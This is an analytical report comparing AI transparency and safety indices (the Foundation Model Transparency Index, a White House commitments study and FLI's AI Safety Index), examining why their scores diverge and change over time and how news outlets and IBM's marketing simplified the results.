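OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which had joined a year after the first companies, came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. OpenAI didn't earn the points for detecting insider threats, describing its models' limitations, describing appropriate uses, or giving its trust and safety teams enough power. No company, including OpenAI, earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

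This scoring also has hidden weights. Public reporting counts three and a half times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, because it has seven indicators rather than two. Half of the 16 companies made no models that produce images or sound, so the promise to mark such material didn't apply to them, but each still got all four points for it. Those points made up a quarter of IBM's 16. Without those four indicators, IBM's score would fall from 53% to 46%, and Anthropic's from 80% to 77%.

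Vague wording was another problem. The companies promised, for example, to work on "protecting children" without saying what that required. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A high score is therefore evidence that a company did something about most of its promises, but weak evidence that it did enough.

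Six companies appear in both this study and the 2025 FMTI, and four of them are also in the AI Safety Index.

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | FMTI (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | 2.28 (C) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google | 77% | 41 | 2.01 (C) |
| Amazon | 67% | 39 | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | 1.32 (D+) |
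| IBM | 53% | 95 | not graded |

IBM ranks last of the six companies in the first column and first in the second, while OpenAI drops from first to fifth. Rank correlation measures how well two orders match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It is about −0.3 between the White House study and the FMTI but rises to about 0.3 without IBM, so the apparent conflict between the two rankings depends on one company.

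Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both studies, and both studies use yes-or-no indicators and rely on companies' own statements. The difference must therefore come mainly from the questions, the evidence and the dates, rather than from rival teams with different standards.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors face the same problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six well-known agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms and found correlations between agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99, partly because they all estimate the chance that a borrower will default. ESG raters and the makers of AI indices have no such agreed target.

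The researchers divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope divergence arises when one agency covers a subject that another leaves out, such as lobbying. Measurement divergence arises when two agencies assess the same subject differently. For example, one might judge a firm's treatment of workers by how many workers leave, while another counts how many sue. Weight divergence arises when agencies disagree about how much a subject should count.

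To separate the three, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and gave every firm a score in each category from each agency. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. In simplified form, the difference between agencies A and B on a subject that both cover is:

wᴬxᴬ − wᴮxᴮ = wᴬ(xᴬ − xᴮ) + (wᴬ − wᴮ)xᴮ

The first term on the right is the measurement part and the second is the weight part. Subjects that only one agency covers make up the scope part. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The result was similar with another organisation's list of categories and with data from a later year. If AI indices are similar, arguing about weights will do little to reconcile them.

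The AI indices have too few companies in common for anyone to estimate reliable percentages, but the same three parts help explain individual cases. OpenAI's two scores are 48 points apart, and differences in scope account for up to half of that gap. The White House promises don't cover the size of the training data, the computing power or the cost of building a model, and OpenAI earned at most three of the FMTI's 34 upstream points. On the other 66 indicators, it earned about half of the available points. Excluding the indicators on usage and impact as well, which the promises also leave out, raises its score to between 56% and 59%.

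Differences in measurement probably explain most of the rest. All 16 companies earned the White House point for reporting what their models can do. The FMTI has four indicators on that subject, with stricter requirements such as repeatable tests, and OpenAI met only one. OpenAI also earned all the White House points for testing its models for dangers but only three of the FMTI's five points on risks.

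The same subject can count for more in one index than in another. Protecting model weights from theft accounts for three of the 30 White House indicators and one of the FMTI's 100. OpenAI earned two of the three White House points, which added 6.7 percentage points to its score on that index. It also earned the FMTI point, which added one percentage point to its FMTI score.

IBM's case has more to do with what each index measures. A company can earn a point in the FMTI by honestly answering "no", as IBM did on testing with governments, but not in the White House study. In that study, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by signing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

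The sources of evidence also differed. Wang and colleagues found nothing from IBM on protecting model weights, but IBM earned the FMTI point on that subject in 2025 after writing its own report. IBM's lower score in the earlier study therefore partly reflects what outsiders could find at the time.

Anthropic ranks first in the AI Safety Index and fourth in the FMTI mostly because the indices cover different companies. The three companies above it in the FMTI are not in the AI Safety Index, and among the eight companies that appear in both, Anthropic ranks first each time. The rank correlation for those eight is about 0.8, which is high for two indices with different aims. Their shared reliance on public information probably contributes to the agreement.

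DeepSeek is the main exception. It ranks fourth of the eight in the FMTI and seventh in the AI Safety Index. At least nine of its 32 FMTI points come from the upstream domain, which covers the resources used to build a model, a subject the AI Safety Index barely covers. Without that domain, DeepSeek would rank below Meta in the FMTI, as it does in the AI Safety Index, so the two indices disagree about DeepSeek partly because they differ in scope.

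Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's general opinion of a firm seemed to influence its scores in individual categories. A firm that scored high in one category tended to get high scores from the same agency in the others. This rater effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for which firm and category the agency was assessing.

A reviewer's general opinion of a company probably affects grades more in the AI Safety Index than in the FMTI, whose narrow questions leave less room for it. For example, a reviewer who trusts Anthropic might grade it a little generously in every domain of the AI Safety Index. Anthropic's lead in five of the six domains could come from this effect, from generally better practices, or from both. The Future of Life Institute could investigate this with its reviewers' unpublished grades.

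## Whether scores from different years can be compared

The FMTI's best-known finding is that its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of the year before "has deteriorated". Companies in the same edition at least answer the same questions, but the two averages are based on different questions because the team changed four things at once.

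| | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | The original 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted from old ones, 55 new |
| Companies | 14 | 13, of which 9 had appeared in 2024 |
| Authors of the transparency reports | The companies, in every case | The companies for 7, the FMTI team for 6 |
| Flagship models | GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, among others | New models for all nine returning companies, such as o3, Llama 4 and Medium 3 |

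Wan and colleagues name all four as possible causes of the fall, and Stanford University (2025) mentioned the new criteria when it announced the figures. They do not estimate how many points each cause contributed. The published scores are enough to estimate the effect of the change of companies fairly exactly and that of the change of authors roughly, but not the effect of the new criteria.

### The nine companies in both editions

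A matched comparison uses only the companies that appear in both editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

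The overall average fell 17 points, but the nine companies scored in both years lost about 6 points on average. The other 11 points come from changes in the list of companies. The five scored only in 2024 averaged about 63 and included that year's top scorer, the group behind the open model StarCoder, with 85. Removing them lowered the overall average by 2.6 points. Adding the four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5, lowered it by another 8.5.

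None of the newly added companies had agreed to write a report, so the team would have excluded them under its 2024 rule of scoring only volunteers. Under that rule, the 2025 average would have been 54, down 4 points from 2024. The wider selection represents the industry in 2025 more accurately, but it also means that the 2024 average was probably too high to use as a baseline.

A change in who writes a company's report also makes its scores harder to compare. Anthropic and Mistral, which stopped writing their own reports, lost 42 of the 55 points that the nine companies lost in total. The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell from 56 to 54. But Mistral's switch to a closed flagship model may account for most of its loss.

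Scores changed more than these small averages suggest. Seven of the nine companies scored lower, and the median of the nine fell from 55 to 41. In the average, IBM's gain alone offsets Meta's loss. Excluding IBM, which had the largest rise, and Mistral, which had the largest fall, the companies lost 7 points on average, so the average drop of about 6 points doesn't depend on those two extremes. The spread of scores changed far more than the average did. The nine scores ranged from 41 to 75 in 2024 and from 18 to 95 a year later.

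A matched comparison also misses changes at companies that were not scored in both years. Microsoft and Stability AI had scores in 2024 but not in 2025, so the comparison cannot show whether either has become more secretive.

### What the new criteria did to the scores

Stricter criteria could explain some of the remaining 6 points, and they clearly lowered scores on certain subjects. In 2024, according to Bommasani and colleagues, companies earned 89% of the available points for describing their models' capabilities. In 2025 they earned 40%, and the nine returning companies earned only 44%. Companies still promote their models' capabilities to sell them, and 12 of the 13 published test results, but the team had started to ask for more than a description. One of the four capability indicators now requires a company to measure how far its training data overlaps with its test questions, and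 no company earned that point.

Merging indicators had a similar effect. The old index had six indicators for a model's basic features, and companies earned 89% of those points. The 2025 index gives a single point for all of these features. A company that discloses everything except the model's size used to lose one point, but now earns no points for basic features.

The team may also have scored less generously over time. In the first two editions, it usually rounded up when an answer seemed to deserve half a point, but in 2024 it said it might round down in future. Wan and colleagues do not say whether it started rounding down.

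Other changes made it easier for companies to score well, such as asking for the five largest sources of data instead of a complete list. The published totals don't show which set of changes had more effect. The team meant the new criteria to be stricter, so the changes probably lowered the average, but it is possible in principle that they raised it, in which case disclosure fell by more than 6 points.

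### Disclosures that companies dropped

The best evidence of a real decline comes from the companies' answers. If a company gave a figure in 2024 but none in 2025, it disclosed less about its flagship model, regardless of how the indicator was worded. Wan and colleagues found several such cases.

| Company | Subject | Answer in 2024 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of the training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | None |
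| AI21 Labs | Energy used in training | 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours | A reference to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes |
| OpenAI | Who supplied the computing power | Microsoft Azure | None |
| OpenAI | How it enforces its rules for users | Human reviewers and automated systems, with warnings, suspensions and bans | A remark that the model can refuse some requests for images |
| Meta | What the model may and may not do | Three categories of forbidden content | None |
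| Amazon | How it handles new versions of a model | Notice to customers and time to switch | A statement that it does not publish this for its Nova models |

OpenAI did not disclose its computing provider, although this is one of the easiest facts about a model to disclose and nine of the 13 companies did so. AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing the amount of computing used in training and the resulting carbon emissions. It had first published an emissions figure during the 2024 edition, so it disclosed emissions for only one flagship model.

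When a developer does not publish a technical report for a new model, it can lose points on several indicators at once. Meta published a report with Llama 2 but none with Llama 4, and it lost points on the stages of training, the aims of each stage and the instructions it gave to people who produced training data. Its score fell in all three domains, by 8 points upstream, 13 on the model and 8 downstream.

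None of these companies retracted its 2024 answers, which are still public. But those answers describe older models, and the companies chose not to publish the same facts about the newer ones. Anyone who wants to understand the models people use now therefore has less information.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it consists of examples. With the same nine companies and nine unchanged indicators, there are 81 pairs of answers to compare. Wan and colleagues call this their most controlled comparison, but they describe individual cases and do not report how many answers got better or worse. That count would be more convincing than the 17-point fall, even though nine indicators cannot represent a hundred.

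IBM's and Writer's scores rose instead. IBM gained 12 points upstream, 6 on the model and 13 downstream, while most of Writer's gain came from its answers about distribution and use. Their results show that the new criteria did not force scores down, and that a company can answer most of the questions if it wants to. IBM's flagship model had closed weights in 2024 and open weights in 2025, which may explain some of its rise. The switch can't be the whole explanation, because AI21 Labs also made it and lost 9 points.

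Disclosure about flagship models probably declined at most of the returning companies, and steeply at Meta and Mistral. The evidence doesn't support a precise figure, such as 17 points, for the industry as a whole.

### The rise from 2023 to 2024

The increase of the year before, when the average went from 37 to 58 in about six months, deserves the same scrutiny because the team changed its method. It searched for information itself in 2023 but asked the companies to supply it in 2024. The team used the same 100 indicators and the same thresholds in both editions, so the criteria can't explain the rise. The choice of companies can't explain much of it either, because the eight that appeared in both editions gained 19 points on average.

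The team scored the same model both times for three companies, which isolates the effect of asking companies to disclose information. AI21 Labs' score rose by 50 points, Meta's by 6 and OpenAI's by 1. OpenAI's only new disclosure about GPT-4 was that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

About half of AI21 Labs' 75 points in 2024 came from information it had not published before. The other half, about 37 points, came from material that was public before the 2024 edition began, yet the company had earned only 25 points in 2023. The extra 12 or so points must reflect documents the first search missed, material published between the two editions, or clearer explanations of existing material.

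Without the 14 points from new information, the 14 companies would have averaged about 44 in 2024, much closer to the first edition's 37. These gains were real, since the public learned things it could not have known before, but some took little effort. The share of points companies earned on the treatment of data workers rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they employed no outside workers of this kind. Among the other 11, the share was 36%.

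A first questionnaire also prompts companies to disclose facts they had never thought to publish. This can happen only once, so part of the 2024 rise was never likely to be repeated. The 2025 fall looks larger than it should because every company in the 2024 edition had volunteered, and many still had an unusual amount of information that was easy to disclose.

Six companies have appeared in all three editions. Their average score was 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so it was higher in 2025 than in 2023 even though the team had meant to make the questions harder. Their ranking changed more than their average. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to last among the six and OpenAI from second to fifth, while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first and Anthropic from fourth to second. These shifts in ranking are stronger evidence of a real change in transparency than a shift in the average,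 because generally stricter criteria affect every company. However, new questions may also change the ranking if they suit one company better than another.

### Grade changes in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes the opposite approach and tries to keep its indicators "largely stable". In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), 35 of the 37 indicators come from the previous edition. The two new ones, on serious incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain.

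The table lists the July 2026 results alongside those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*. It omits Mistral, which joined in 2026 with a score of 0.33.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
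| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03, from just above the 2.3 required for a C+ to just below it. FLI's results table marks this change with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither gets an arrow because their letter grades stayed the same. Readers can follow a company over time more accurately by using the scores instead of the letter grades.

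The average score across all companies fell from 1.56 to 1.27 between the last two editions. As with the FMTI, part of the fall comes from the addition of a new company, in this case Mistral. Without Mistral, the latest average is 1.39, so a little over half of the fall remains.

#### Why xAI fell

xAI's loss of 0.52 is too large to blame on a grade boundary. The new indicators can explain very little of it. The company already had an F for current harms in December 2025, and it got another in July 2026. An F covers every average below 0.7, so xAI can have lost less than 0.7 in that domain, which comes to less than 0.12 overall. More than three-quarters of the fall must come from domains whose indicators did not change.

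xAI's grades fell most in information sharing, from a C to a D, and in governance, from a D to an F. Not answering the survey also hurts a company most in these two domains, because answering it counts towards information sharing and nearly half of its questions are about whistleblowing, which is part of governance. This suggests that xAI's decision not to respond was an important cause of the drops.

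But Z.ai, which answered the survey, also dropped from a D to an F in governance, as did DeepSeek, which didn't answer. The same drop at three companies suggests that the panel may have become stricter. Reviewers also criticized xAI's conduct, including its lack of any visible safety team. FLI's published results don't show how much of xAI's drop came from its conduct, from missing evidence or from the panel's standards.

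#### A stable list is not a stable standard

The risk assessment grades also suggest that the standard moved. The domain's six indicators stayed the same, yet six of the eight returning companies got a lower grade. OpenAI fell from a B to a C+ even though FLI praises its "broader evaluation suite" and now ranks it first in the domain. One possible reason is that the models have become more dangerous. FLI describes the first half of 2026 as a turning point, when Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. A reviewer could reasonably think that tests adequate for an older model are inadequate for Mythos.

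DeepSeek's scores are harder to explain this way. They nearly tripled in five months, then fell by more than half in the next seven. A company's safety practices can change quickly, but such large swings in both directions are probably partly due to changes in the available evidence or in how reviewers interpreted it.

The two indices therefore have different weaknesses. The FMTI team writes down its thresholds, so everyone can see that they changed. FLI keeps its list of indicators but lets reviewers decide how to weight them and what counts as a good performance, so the reviewers' standards can change without any record.

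### Keeping old and new scores comparable

An index that never changes also loses value. By 2024, developers could earn points on the original FMTI indicators with empty descriptions, and the indicators did not cover new subjects such as AI agents. Keeping them unchanged would have made scores comparable across years, but those scores would have measured the wrong things. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Human Development Index was revised several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely because of academic criticism, and remains one of the most trusted indices of its kind.

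What the FMTI lacks is a bridge between the old criteria and the new. The usual remedy is to score one year under both. The change in a company's score then separates into two parts:

new₂₀₂₅ − old₂₀₂₄ = (new₂₀₂₅ − old₂₀₂₅) + (old₂₀₂₅ − old₂₀₂₄)

The average score of the nine returning companies fell by 6.1 points in 2025, when the criteria also changed. Comparing their 2025 scores under the old and new criteria would show the effect of the criteria, and comparing their scores under the old criteria in both years would show the change in what they disclose. Both comparisons need 2025 scores under the old criteria, which the team did not measure. If the companies would have averaged 55 on the old indicators that year, nearly all of the fall is due to the criteria; if they would have averaged 49, none of it is.

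Scoring each of the nine companies on 91 old indicators as well would have required 819 more decisions, on top of the 1,300 that the team made. Companies would also have had to answer nearly twice as many questions, and some already found one set too much work. A sample of 20 or 30 old indicators would give a less precise comparison but take much less work.

Rescoring old reports is a poor substitute. The companies never saw the 55 new questions in 2024, so their reports would score zero for facts they might have disclosed if asked. The team could fairly rescore only the indicators it kept or adapted, and even there some answers would fail because nobody had asked for the extra detail.

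A simpler option is for the team to promise to keep a core of perhaps 30 indicators unchanged for several editions, report a separate score for them, and revise the rest as the technology changes. But companies would learn which questions return and might concentrate on those. For the AI Safety Index, reviewers could regrade a few of the previous edition's evidence sheets along with the new ones, ideally without knowing which was which. If the old sheets got lower grades the second time, FLI would know that its panel had become stricter and by roughly how much.

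Wan and colleagues expect the European Union's rules on training data to raise FMTI scores from 2026 onwards. They can test this prediction in the next edition only if they keep the relevant indicators the same.

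## How the findings reach the public

Few people will read the FMTI team's paper or the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets. Most are more likely to see the scores in a headline, a newsletter or an advertisement, after several writers have shortened the original. Following a claim from one text to the next shows where writers drop its qualifications. A dozen or so texts can't show how common each kind of mistake is, because they aren't a representative sample of the coverage.

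### What the publishers cut first

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued its July 2026 results as a full report, a web page and a two-page sheet. FLI lists nine key findings on the web page and six on the sheet. One of the three left off the sheet is that companies are publishing fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approach in the US and the EU, though FLI thinks the frameworks still have "weak teeth". Unlike the sheet, the web page also lists recent progress at six of the nine companies, such as Google DeepMind's strong watermarking.

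The sheet also leaves out FLI's admissions that it cannot verify what companies say and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A newcomer needs to know both, and they would fit into two sentences. FLI calls the index "impartial" on the sheet and, a few lines later, states that it wants to put pressure on companies' reputations.

Short versions can also introduce mistakes. On both the web page and the sheet, FLI writes that no company exceeds a C− for existential safety, which suggests that at least one company got a C−, but the highest grade in the sheet's table is a D+. A journalist who relied on the sentence would make the companies look slightly better than the panel's grades do.

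FLI's press release for the December 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025) lists all eight graded companies as "participating companies", but only five had answered the survey. FLI grades companies whether or not they cooperate, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Meta, which did not answer, had cooperated.

### How a lower average became a "decline"

The FMTI's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the team scored different companies and probably also because it asked stricter questions. Wan and colleagues discuss these complications in their paper's section on trends over time, but in the abstract they mention the new indicators in one sentence and state in the next that progress has deteriorated, without connecting the two. They also give the new average there as 40, although the exact figure, 40.69, rounds to 41, so later writers disagree about whether the average fell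 by 17 or 18 points.

The index's website is more careful. Bommasani and colleagues write there that "Companies score worse this year", a claim about scores that is hard to dispute. They explain that they made several indicators harder to satisfy, and they describe the changes in a separate section. They also note that two companies improved a lot and that the average is still four points higher than in 2023.

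Stanford HAI's announcement is headlined "Transparency in AI is on the Decline". It first mentions the change of criteria in the eighth paragraph, where it introduces the two averages with the words "With this change in criteria in mind". The next sentence presents the falls in Meta's and Mistral's scores as large decreases in transparency. The announcement does not explain that the team made many of the criteria stricter, which could have lowered the scores.

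Four of the paper's authors, Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Alexander Wan and Percy Liang, signed the announcement, so this simplification can't be blamed only on a press office.

Stanford's main news site then reprinted Stanford HAI's text with a new subheading about a "significant decline from last year" and a boxed three-point summary. Neither mentions the new criteria, although the original clause about them is still in the eighth paragraph. The site labels the article a one-minute read, and a reader who stopped after a minute would probably not get that far.

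Stanford HAI, the institute that had announced the claim, left the caveat out of the highlight on transparency in its *AI Index Report 2026*. The highlight opens with the claim that AI companies "grew less transparent this year", then gives the averages of 37, 58 and 40 as if the team had measured all three on the same scale.

Writers outside Stanford went further. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* calls the pattern "unambiguous" and describes companies as "steadily less willing" to disclose how they build their models. Even at face value, the scores don't show a steady fall, because the average rose by 21 points between the first two editions. The title is closer to a narrower finding by Wan and colleagues, who report that the developers of the models thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it. The title doesn't accurately describe total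 scores, since Anthropic came fourth and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last.

FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, a post on an obscure website, is useful only as an example of a third-hand copy. According to the post, the FMTI "collapsed" from 58 points last year to 40 in 2026. The score of 40 dates from December 2025, and the writer probably took the 2026 date from the AI Index report. The writer also calculates a 31% drop, which makes sense only if both scores come from the same questions.

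None of these writers changed the claim much. The researchers put their caveat some distance from the number, and later writers copied the number without it. A caveat is more likely to be repeated if it is part of the claim. The team could have written that seven of the nine companies it scored in both years got lower scores on a new and mostly stricter set of questions. This is less dramatic than a decline in transparency, but it would be accurate if a journalist copied it in full.

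### Trends in the first two editions

Journalists also reported trends from the earlier editions. In 2023, The Decoder's *Foundation Model Transparency Index shows lack of transparency among AI companies* reported that, according to the index's first edition, most companies were becoming less transparent. OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4 was a reason to think so, but the index could show only that transparency was low, because the team had no earlier scores for comparison.

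The following year, CIO Dive reported that transparency had "generally improved" over seven months, citing a 21-point rise in the average score. This claim was better founded because the index team had kept the same questions, although it had changed how it gathered evidence.

Changes in the team's method explain part of the shift in the headlines, which portrayed AI companies as becoming more secretive in 2023, more open in 2024 and more secretive again in 2025. The rest reflects real changes in the companies' openness.

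### The July 2026 safety grades in the news

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* leads with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. It gives Anthropic's grade, a C+, a little later. Axios explains that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public information, and names the four companies that did not answer the survey.

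Axios also reports that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers are seriously worried about advanced AI. This background lets readers judge the grades as they would an environmental group's report on pollution, though it doesn't make the grades wrong.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source developers. It argues that businesses which download a model can add whatever safety controls they need, and that a few companies should not decide in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint has some basis, because FLI's indicator on protecting safeguards is hard to satisfy once a model's weights are public. But FLI also advised Mistral to publish a safety framework and a description of its governance, which a company can do whether or not it releases its weights. Moreover, Mistral's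 flagship in the 2025 FMTI was a closed model.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) came out a month later for people who buy and run business software. It leads with the C+ and gives the top three scores to two decimal places. In the second paragraph, eWeek warns that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely a model performs in use. It later adds that they are averages of expert judgements and that nobody audited the models in operation. This is close to the limitation that FLI left off its two-page sheet.

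eWeek took the grades for existential safety from the table and so avoided the misleading sentence about a C−. It also included a detail that Axios left out, which is that some of the weakened pledges now depend on what competitors do. On the other hand, eWeek quotes no company and doesn't mention that FLI campaigns on AI risk. Its headline is also broader than the evidence, since Microsoft and Amazon are major developers and the panel graded neither of them.

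Both outlets attribute the finding about pledges to the panel. Axios reports that the panel "described" the changes as moving the goalposts, and eWeek reports that it "concluded" that the companies had weakened their commitments. FLI's staff wrote its summary, which states the finding in the institute's own words and includes a few remarks from unnamed reviewers. The institute does not report how many of the seven agreed. The articles therefore make the finding sound more like a collective verdict by outside experts than FLI's summary does.

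News agencies supply the same story to many outlets, so their wording reaches many readers. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) comes from the agency AFP. According to its summary, Anthropic scored highest but the industry as a whole fails to deal with "existential" threats. The headline's term "think tank" is a generous description of FLI, because it suggests an organisation that mainly does research.

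Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, went further than any of these outlets. The newsletter opens by saying that, according to independent experts, Anthropic is "the safest AI company in the world", and then turns to reports that link its technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. The experts had compared nine companies and ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, but had not concluded that it was safe. The story's contrast depends partly on this exaggeration, although the questions about the strike are serious without it.

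### The December 2025 edition and the "most harmful" AI

A headline about the previous edition was much less accurate. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* never identifies the AI its headline refers to, and nobody in the article says the quoted phrase "most harmful". The article reports that Alibaba Cloud had the lowest overall grade, just behind DeepSeek. That grade covers a company's safety practices and disclosure, and no part of the index adds up the harm each company has caused. xAI got an F in current harms, one of the index's six domains, but its overall grade was higher than Alibaba Cloud's.

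A caption in The Independent's article also says researchers rated "apps like ChatGPT and Gemini", but the panel graded companies. The text attributes the assessment to experts "at" FLI, although the reviewers came from outside the institute, and it doesn't explain how they reached their grades. Still, The Independent did more than most outlets to get the companies' side. It quotes OpenAI and Google on their safety work and says it asked five other companies for comment.

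Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* is a fairly restrained summary of the same edition. Fortune republished it three days after the index came out, with almost the same text but a different headline, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025). The new headline names Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst grades possible on "an existential safety index", but FLI's index covers safety in general, and existential safety is one of its domains. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also got an F in that domain, but they are probably less familiar to Fortune's readers. A photograph of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accompanies the story.

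Many people read only the headline, so republishing a careful article under a harsher headline can change the message for most of its audience. Republishing also makes the coverage look more independent than it is, because two outlets have published the same journalist's work.

The five articles below show how much readers learned about where the scores came from. A journalist may have asked a company for comment even if the article doesn't quote it.

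| Article | What comes first | Does it explain the method? | Does it include companies' views? | Does it state the publisher's aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, July 2026 | Weakened pledges, then Anthropic's C+ | Yes, and it names the companies that skipped the survey | Yes, Mistral's | Yes, as a reason for caution |
| eWeek, August 2026 | No company above a C+ | Yes, with a warning about what the scores leave out | No | No |
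| The Independent, December 2025 | "Most harmful" AI, then failure to manage catastrophic risks | No | Yes, OpenAI's and Google's | No, it only calls FLI a nonprofit |
| Tech Brew, December 2025, and Kulp in Fortune | Few grades above a C | Briefly | No | Partly, through FLI's calls for regulation |
| The Decoder, 2023 | Low transparency, with top scores of 47 to 54 | Briefly | No | Yes, to guide lawmakers and push companies to disclose more |

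Of the five outlets, only Axios explains the method, quotes a company and describes the publisher's politics. Its article is short, so lack of space is a weak reason for the others to omit these details.

### How IBM advertises its 95

A company with a good score also has a reason to publicise it. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* reports the score and IBM's 23-point lead correctly. But the title presents a high disclosure score as leadership in responsible AI, which the index doesn't measure.

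Most of the article describes how IBM builds its Granite models. The company filters its training data for hate speech and pirated material, and it has about 80 written policies for how a model should handle sensitive questions. The article concludes that businesses can depend on Granite "whatever their business needs". IBM's practices may well be good, but the FMTI team did not judge how well they work, and a customer could easily take the score of 95 as an endorsement of everything else in the article.

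An IBM Research article openly uses the company's FMTI result for commercial purposes, presenting it as one of several credentials that support IBM's pitch to customers. In the article, an IBM Research manager describes showing customers "how the sausage is made" as part of that pitch. The article also cites validation from "two independent organizations", but it doesn't mention IBM's partnership with the Stanford centres behind the index, which the FMTI team disclosed. If Stanford is one of the two organizations, the partnership may affect how readers judge its independence.

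IBM also cites its top ranking on a product page, *Granite trust, safety and security*, under "Industry-leading transparency". That description is accurate, but the page is about trust, safety and security, and the FMTI supports a claim about only one kind of trust, that IBM tells the public more than its competitors do.

IBM has also applied the result to newer models. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, which promotes the documentation for Granite 4.0, says that the company's models "hold the number one spot" in the index. The FMTI team had scored Granite 3.3. IBM may disclose just as much about Granite 4.0, but the ranking doesn't cover that version.

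Before IBM scored 95 on the FMTI, it promoted a "top five rank" from the 2024 edition, in which it scored 64 out of 100. The rank sounds much better than the score, and a company can choose to advertise whichever is more flattering.

### What grades, rankings and averages hide

Letter grades are easy to report because almost everyone who went to school knows that an A is good and an F is bad. They also imply a pass mark. FLI's scale has one, since an F is a fail, but the FMTI does not. Fortune (2023) nevertheless reported on the FMTI's first edition under a headline about AI models that "flunk" a transparency test, and The Decoder wrote that nearly all developers "fail" on training data because their scores were well below 50%. A score of 50 has no special meaning in the FMTI, and whether it is good enough depends on which facts are missing and who needs them.

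An overall grade also hides what a company does well or badly. Anthropic's C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. A business choosing a supplier may care most about governance or current harms, and can learn more from the grades for those domains than from the overall grade. FLI publishes them all in the same table, but most headlines have room for only one grade.

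Rankings show who is ahead, but not whether the leader is good, how large the gaps are or who is missing. Krishan turned a rank into an absolute judgement by calling one company "safest". FLI invites a similar misreading of the lowest rank when it writes on its web page that Mistral, the top European AI company, "scored dead last on safety". Mistral was last of nine companies that FLI had picked for their importance. Hundreds of smaller developers that FLI didn't grade may have weaker safety practices.

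A ranking also presents every company's result as equally settled. Fortune pointed out in 2023 that Amazon's score of 12, the lowest that year, was for a model the company had not yet released to the general public. This is a reasonable explanation for at least some of the missing documentation, and a bare list of scores would omit it.

An average reduces a whole industry to one number, which makes it the easiest result to quote and probably the least informative. In the 2025 FMTI, the median score was only 35, but the average was 41, which suggests that a typical company discloses about two-fifths of what the team asks for. Without IBM, the average would have been 36. Stanford HAI's announcement gives a better picture by describing three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. The AI Index highlight mentions only the averages.

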